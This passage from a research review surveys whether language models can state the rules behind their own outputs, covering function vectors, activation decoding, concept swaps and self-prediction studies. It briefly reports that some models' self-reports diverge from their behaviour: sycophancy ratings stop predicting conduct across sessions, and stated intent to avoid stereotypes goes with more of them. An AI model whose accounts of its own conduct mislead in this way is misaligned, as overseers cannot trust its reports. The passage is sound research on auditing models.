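Knowing where to find the internal rule would make it easier to patch. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model condenses its examples into a single list of numbers, called a task vector. Researchers extract this vector from the last token of the prompt, typically the arrow after a new input, as in "Egypt →" (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025). If they insert a vector from a prompt about capital cities into a prompt with no examples, the model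 can answer "Cairo".

At about the same time, Todd and colleagues developed function vectors, which come from a few attention heads chosen for their causal effect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task.
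3. In these shuffled prompts, replace the output of one head at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects, usually the top 20. The sum is the function vector.

The measure in step 3, the causal indirect effect of a head a, is

CIE(a) = P(correct answer | shuffled examples, a set to its average) − P(correct answer | shuffled examples)

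Adding the finished vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers can make the model perform the task without any examples.

A function vector is a natural candidate for the internal rule in the shared-rule account, but most of the evidence comes from simple, familiar tasks such as antonyms and capital cities. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that tasks known from training and new tasks depend on almost entirely separate sets of directions in the activations. Removing the first set impaired familiar tasks but largely spared new ones, while removing the second eliminated nearly all the model's gains from examples of new tasks and barely affected familiar ones. Findings from capital cities may therefore not apply to an invented rule such as the one for "wudsy".

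### Instructions and examples inside the model

If a model represented a task the same way whether it saw examples or read an instruction, a rule stated in words and a rule learned from examples would at least share an internal representation. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They had a large Llama model write instructions from examples, so the instructions were stated rules. They then extracted function vectors from smaller models that were following the best instructions. For this extraction, they replaced the shuffled examples with unrelated text or instructions for other tasks.

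In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent on prompts with neither instructions nor examples. But the instruction vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors built from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only four in common in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. That is still more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share 0.4 on average.

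Using both vectors usually helped more than using either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms. They add that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed, and that they tested small models on simple tasks.

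Following an instruction is also different from writing one, so the study does not directly test where a stated rule comes from. It is more relevant to systems that have a model write a rule and then apply it, because labels based on the rule may come from different parts of the network than labels based on examples, even when the labels agree. Models also behave differently when given a description instead of examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measured how many examples a task description was worth to a model. Language models underused very specific descriptions when they answered without reasoning, and most used them about as well as an ideal statistical learner only when they could reason first.

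### Putting an internal summary into words

If researchers could translate a function vector into English, they could compare it with the rule the model states. The simplest method is to feed the vector directly into the network's last step, which turns activations into words, and see which words it makes more likely. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tried this for 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even vectors that made a model perform a task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time mostly gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Todd and colleagues had noticed something similar. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception, because in one Llama model about 82 per cent of its top tokens were single characters, though not the right ones. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors work as instructions to the rest of the network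 and don't contain the answers.

Nadaf's score counted words that were correct answers, such as "Paris", but not words that named the task, such as "capital". Whichever kind of word is counted, a list of fragments can't serve as a stated rule.

Newer methods have a language model describe the activations. Patchscopes and SelfIE, the earlier of these, insert an activation into a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and let a model continue it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe activations without needing labelled explanations.

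Such a description can't show by itself whether the label and the stated rule come from the same internal state. The describing model may supply something it already knows instead of reading it from the activation, so the question in the title of *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applies here. It might also find traces of the individual examples and work out a rule from them, which would be another form of rereading the examples. A description that omits the rule doesn't prove that the rule is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an activation can contain a concept that a trained oracle fails to report. A decoded rule is best treated as a hypothesis and tested by changing the activation and seeing what happens to the labels.

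### Changing what a model reports but not what it does

The closest causal test on a large recent model comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), although it does not involve labelled examples. For each word in Claude Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average, to output that word now or later. They could then swap one concept for another inside the model.

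In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to both kinds of question almost every time and left the continuations largely unaffected.

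The researchers found the same split with line length. When told to continue a text, Claude broke each line at roughly the right column. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46. A swap changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. If labelling from examples resembles continuing a text, a model could follow one rule while a change to its reportable state made it describe another.

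Other answers did depend on the states the model could report. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model first has to identify the animal. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those states changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time. Labelling by a newly inferred rule might work the same way, in which case replacing the rule in those states would change both the label and the stated rule. However, the method works best for single-word concepts, so swapping "blue" for "green" would be easier than replacing a rule such as "if it is a circle, it is blue".

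In the Spanish case, the model used the same information about the passage's language for its answer and its continuation, but that information reached the two outputs by different routes. A change near the source might affect both outputs, while a change further along one route would affect only one. So a patch that changes only the label isn't enough to show that the label and the stated rule have separate origins.

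### An experiment that could decide

A better test would take the internal state from a prompt that fits only one rule and insert it into a prompt that fits two. Then rereading the text could not reveal which rule the researcher had inserted.

If blue triangles and rectangles from the 27 objects are labelled True, and green and yellow circles are labelled False, the labels fit both "it is blue" and "it is not a circle". Three prompts would share eleven of these objects and differ only in their first example.

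| Prompt | First example | Simple rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | Small green triangle, False | "It is blue" |
| Source B | Small green triangle, True | "It is not a circle" |
| Target | Small green circle, False | Both |

The researcher would first check that, without patching, the model labels a large blue circle True after source A and False after source B, and states the matching rules. The researcher would then copy activations from each source into the target, at positions after the first example. One run would ask for the circle's label, and a separate run with the same patch would ask for the rule. The circle has no feature in common with the small green triangle, so copying the triangle's label would not explain a change.

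Suppose a researcher patches a model's run with activations from a source prompt whose examples follow a different rule. If the label and the stated rule both come from one internal rule, the same patches should make both match the source prompt's rule. If they come from separate internal rules, some patches should change the label and others the stated rule. If the model infers the stated rule from the label it has already given, the stated rule should match the source only when the patched label appears in the text before the request for a rule. To test whether the model instead writes a rule first and uses it to choose the label, the researcher can insert a different written rule before the label and check whether the label follows it. This last test requires no access to the model's internals.

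The patch could still carry information about the green triangle, from which the model might work out the rule when asked. Averaging the activations over many sources that imply the same rule through different first examples would reduce this risk. The researcher should also use Eftekharizadeh's controls, by making patches in the same way with the rules scrambled and checking that the edits being compared are equal in size. Layers and positions should be chosen on one set of rules and tested on another. The researcher should run the search twice, once starting from patches that change the label and once from patches that change the statement, because Anthropic's swaps changed reports without changing behaviour.

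The number of prompts matters too. If the statement never changed in 100 prompts where the label did, the true rate at which it changes with the label would probably be below 3 per cent. With only two such prompts, as in the Brown thesis, that rate could be as high as 78 per cent by the same standard.

Researchers outside the leading companies could start with open models. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports causal interventions on Llama 3.1 70B as it inferred tasks from context, so such experiments are feasible on a model that large. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a public tool that translates activations from the newer Qwen3.6-27B into words. Researchers could use it to get an idea of what a patch contains before asking the model for its rule.

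## Separating self-knowledge from rereading the examples

Most people who ask a model for a rule see only its answer. But as the lizard strings showed, a model can state the correct rule just by reading the examples in its prompt, without any knowledge of itself.

Privileged access is knowledge of oneself that an observer with the same evidence would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to judge from their faces or what they say. A model has privileged access to its rule if its statement of the rule draws on something about its own labelling that another reader of the same text could not know.

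A model can appear to have self-knowledge when it is only rereading the examples, even if the labels come from inside the model. Ji-An and colleagues devised a test in which researchers label sentences according to the activations they produce in a model. The model then gets some of the labelled sentences in a prompt and has to label new ones. It can do this better than chance, which suggests that it senses its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated the test with Llama 3.1 in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). For one set of labels, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model, although its only input was the representations of the words before the model had processed them in context. For another set, the researchers changed the procedure so that the labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then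 fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label, so it had apparently been working out the labels from the text.

A model can also reread its own output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* reported that a model could write a sentence and then identify its sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work showed that the model's answer depended on the style of the sentence rather than the actual temperature.

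### Two ways to control for rereading

One control is to ask another model. Both models see the same examples, and the observer also sees the labels that the original model gave to some new inputs. Each then states the rule it thinks the original model is using. The experimenter compares both statements with the original model's labels on further inputs:

advantage = A(r_self) − A(r_other)

A is the agreement measure used earlier, r_self is the model's own statement of the rule, and r_other is the observer's. A positive difference is some evidence of privileged access, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the observer saw.

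Suppose the prompt contains 12 of the 27 objects, with all the blue triangles and rectangles labelled True and all the green and yellow circles labelled False. These labels fit both "it is blue" and "it is not a circle", but the two rules give opposite labels to each of the remaining 15 objects. If a model labels those 15 by "it is not a circle" and states that rule, the rule will match all 15 of its labels. An observer that sees only the examples and prefers colour to shape will state "it is blue", which matches none of them.

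The model may have produced this difference without self-knowledge, by reading the examples twice and preferring a rule about shape both times. If the observer also learns that the model labelled a green triangle True, it can work out the rule "it is not a circle", and the difference disappears.

The other control is to fine-tune the model on the examples and then ask it for the rule in a prompt that contains no examples.

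### Functions learned in training

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on 19 hidden functions, such as x + 14, x mod 2 and x divided by 3 and rounded down. Each had a meaningless six-letter name. A typical training document was a few lines of Python that applied one function to a whole number between −99 and 98, followed by the result. About half of the 96,000 documents were of this kind. The rest used only eight of the 19 functions, combining them or adding numbers to their outputs. No document contained a description of what a function did or a request for a definition.

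The researchers then asked questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?" The model had to answer with a line of Python, which they checked by running it on a range of inputs. To measure how often a right answer would occur by chance, they asked about other names and counted how often the model gave the same definition. A model that knew all 19 functions but not their names would be right one time in 19, or about 5 per cent.

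GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but had trouble with ones like 3x + 2. Its performance was uneven in ways that difficulty doesn't explain. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. After separate training on functions with larger constants, it could define x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible causes. One is the random names, because a name that began with "py" sometimes led the model to misread the question.

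The model might still have recalled training examples when asked and worked out the function from them, which would be a kind of rereading. The researchers doubt this, because GPT-3.5 did worse on all their tasks when it saw the examples in the prompt and had to answer without written reasoning than when it was trained on them. Raising the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. If the model could hardly infer a function from 200 visible examples, it probably couldn't do so from remembered ones in a single step. The comparison is uneven, since the trained model had seen about 5,000 relevant documents for each question, and GPT-4 did better with examples in the prompt. Still, the result makes it more likely that the model had worked out the functions during training.

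Training does not always make a rule easier to state. After Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, it could not state its rules even with examples still in the prompt.

A name may also help by giving the model something to attach a definition to. Another task was closer to ordinary labelling, where the rule has no name. The researchers trained each model on two of five functions without naming either. Every document showed three inputs with their outputs, all from one of the two functions. The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly. When they had to pick the two functions from a list of five, they did better than the baseline but still poorly.

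A task with coins shows why a correct report may not be about the model itself. The researchers trained models on single flips of coins with a hidden bias. After training on a coin that landed heads 80 per cent of the time, the models predicted heads more than 90 per cent of the time. An answer of "80 per cent" would describe the coin correctly but misdescribe the model's predictions. When the researchers rescored the models' free answers against the bias the models had learned, GPT-4's scores rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so it is unclear whether the models were reporting the coin's bias or their own.

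### Preferences learned in training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, compared models' reports with what the models did, and not just with the training data. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

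score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here oᵢ is the option's value for an attribute, adjusted to a common scale, and ωᵢ is that attribute's weight. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data.

They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighed each attribute, without giving the choice itself. This kept a model from inferring the weights from its earlier choices. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense either, because the weights were random and a character was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one.

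The table gives the correlations between the different sets of weights.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Used by the trained model and reported by the untrained one | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Used and reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models' reports show that guesswork could not explain the result. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The highest correlation researchers have found between the weights people report and the weights they use is about 0.80.

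Training on accurate reports also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. The correlation between used and reported weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests the models had learned more than how to report preferences instilled by earlier training. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because these preferences were not random, and a model could use what most people prefer to predict, for example, that it would favour a larger flat.

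Even with random weights, a model might have inferred the intended weights from the training examples and reported those, without drawing on whatever produced its choices. If GPT-4o had reported the intended weights perfectly, its reports would have correlated at 0.84 with the weights it used, higher than any correlation it achieved. Training on reports may have encouraged models to report the intended weights, since it treated them as the correct answers. The most informative cases would be the attributes where a model's choices departed furthest from the intended weights. If its reports followed its choices there, knowledge of the training data would not easily explain them.

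Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to have a preference may also have made it tend to describe that preference correctly, without inspecting its own processing.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Any capable model trained on the same documents could learn that a function adds 14, so being able to state this rule is not privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained another on the same number and mix of facts about the first. If the facts were all that mattered, neither model should have been consistently better at predicting the first model's behaviour.

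The questions took the form "Suppose you were asked the following", followed by a prompt and a question about the model's answer, such as what its second character would be or whether it would be an even number. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The researchers trained them on six datasets and tested them on six others.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. Training on more data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was under one percentage point.

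Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

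The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then report the "u". Models can't produce a whole story internally before answering, which would explain why they could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write.

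In self-simulation, a model runs the same process that produces its labels. It could predict this way that it would label a green triangle True without knowing the rule behind that label. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour disappeared when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

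Lindsey describes a result from Laine and colleagues that bears more directly on rules. They gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked each model to predict which rule it would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

### The objection from similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than another model does just because the two differ. A fair comparison needs an almost identical model as the observer, so they tested 21 open models, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

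One experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in a single feature, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, came from asking the model which sentence was better and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers. If models have privileged access, a model's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches a near-twin's.

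The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than this trend would lead one to expect. The models judged the sentences well whether measured by their answers or their probabilities, so the result wasn't due to a failure to understand the questions.

This does not refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict their own behaviour. Without such training, the models in the earlier study did little better than always guessing the most common answer. But the objection does apply to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because the two models are not closely alike. It applies less to the test in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour.

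Lindsey thinks the evidence shows that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned concepts. He doesn't think it shows that a model is aware of how it processes information. A model that prefers shape to colour both times it reads the same 12 objects would fit his account.

### The dispute in 2026

The evidence from 2026 points both ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes closest to the first control. It measured how much explanations of a model's behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. In every family tested, the model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families that had seen only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of this advantage may have come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma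 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning. Because the outside models came from other families, similarity could still explain part of the advantage.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no advantage. They looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Such experiments produced thousands of claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour, each with a measured answer.

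Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about themselves and about each other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. In related tests with Qwen models, training greatly improved self-prediction, but only to about the level that an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached by reading the same conversations without any training on the task.

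Both models have only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Karvonen and colleagues also note that a team led by Belinda Li did find privileged access when models predicted whether removing a hint would change their answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that such findings are expected when a model explains its own activations, because another model first has to learn to interpret unfamiliar representations. They don't consider this evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

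Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also dispute a different kind of evidence. Lindsey had inserted concepts into the activations of Claude models, which sometimes reported an insertion that no outside reader could have known about from the prompt. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a topic, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an insertion in this condition too. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, they failed to tell the two apart. They may therefore have detected only that something was unusual.

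*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) takes no position on whether models without fine-tuning have privileged access. It notes that testing this in the same setting would require training a different model to predict the first one's responses. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

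This summary is reasonable, but the tasks differ in how much they reveal about rules. The advantage is clearest when a model predicts a short output, which it may be able to simulate. Stating a rule is more like predicting which changes to an input would alter the answer, and the results on that task conflict.

### Why to ask in a separate session

A statement can also influence the behaviour it is supposed to describe. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured this effect in 11 models, using questionnaires instead of stated rules. Each questionnaire covered the model's attitudes and intentions towards one specific behaviour. The model then did a task testing that behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a new one with no record of the questionnaire. Neither the questionnaire nor the task included an instruction to be consistent.

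The table shows the correlation between the models' statements and their behavior as the researchers varied settings such as the temperature and the opening instructions.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour vanished when the questionnaire was no longer in view. Their answers were fairly similar in the two arrangements (correlation 0.59) but their behaviour was not (−0.02), so the questionnaire had evidently been shaping the behaviour. Overall, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour across separate conversations. For one version of Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.72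 to −0.14.

For implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes consistently produced more of them. The reports would mislead anyone who took them at face value, but could still be used to predict the behaviour if the reversed relationship were known.

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for any self-report meant to predict how a model will behave in use. The same reasoning applies to rules, such as those GPT-4 wrote just before labelling in the study by Loo and colleagues. But a model in a separate session can still reread the examples if both prompts contain them, so this control is not enough without one of the others.

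### What the controls leave open

If an observer does as well as the model, the model may still have self-knowledge. When the observer has seen enough labels to identify the rule, both can state it perfectly, so the model can't do better. In the study by Plunkett and colleagues, anyone with enough of a model's choices could estimate its weights, as the researchers did. Privileged access is therefore always relative to how much evidence the observer has, and an auditor who can query the model thousands of times may have little need for it.

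If the model describes its rule better than the observer does, the reason may still be that the model is more similar to itself than the observer is, since even a very similar observer differs a little. The closest possible observer is an unmodified copy of the same model. Researchers could use activation patching to change one copy's labelling rule without changing the text it reads, then give the other copy the same examples and some of the new labels. The two copies would have the same habits and knowledge, so if the patched copy described its rule better, the advantage would have to come from its altered internal state.

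Training the rule into the weights removes the examples from the prompt, but it may also teach the model a fact to recite. GPT-3.5 might store "gtipfi adds 14" separately from whatever it uses to compute gtipfi's outputs. Its definition would then be correct, and would usually predict those outputs, without describing how the model produced them. To test for this, researchers could alter the computation without further training and check whether the definition changes too.

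*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes separate directions for familiar and new tasks, which suggests that a model may also store a rule it learned in training differently from one it infers from a prompt. GPT-3.5 was better at stating functions it had learned in training than functions it had to infer from a prompt. A model may therefore be able to report a rule it learned in training but not one it inferred from six strings in a prompt, or the reverse.
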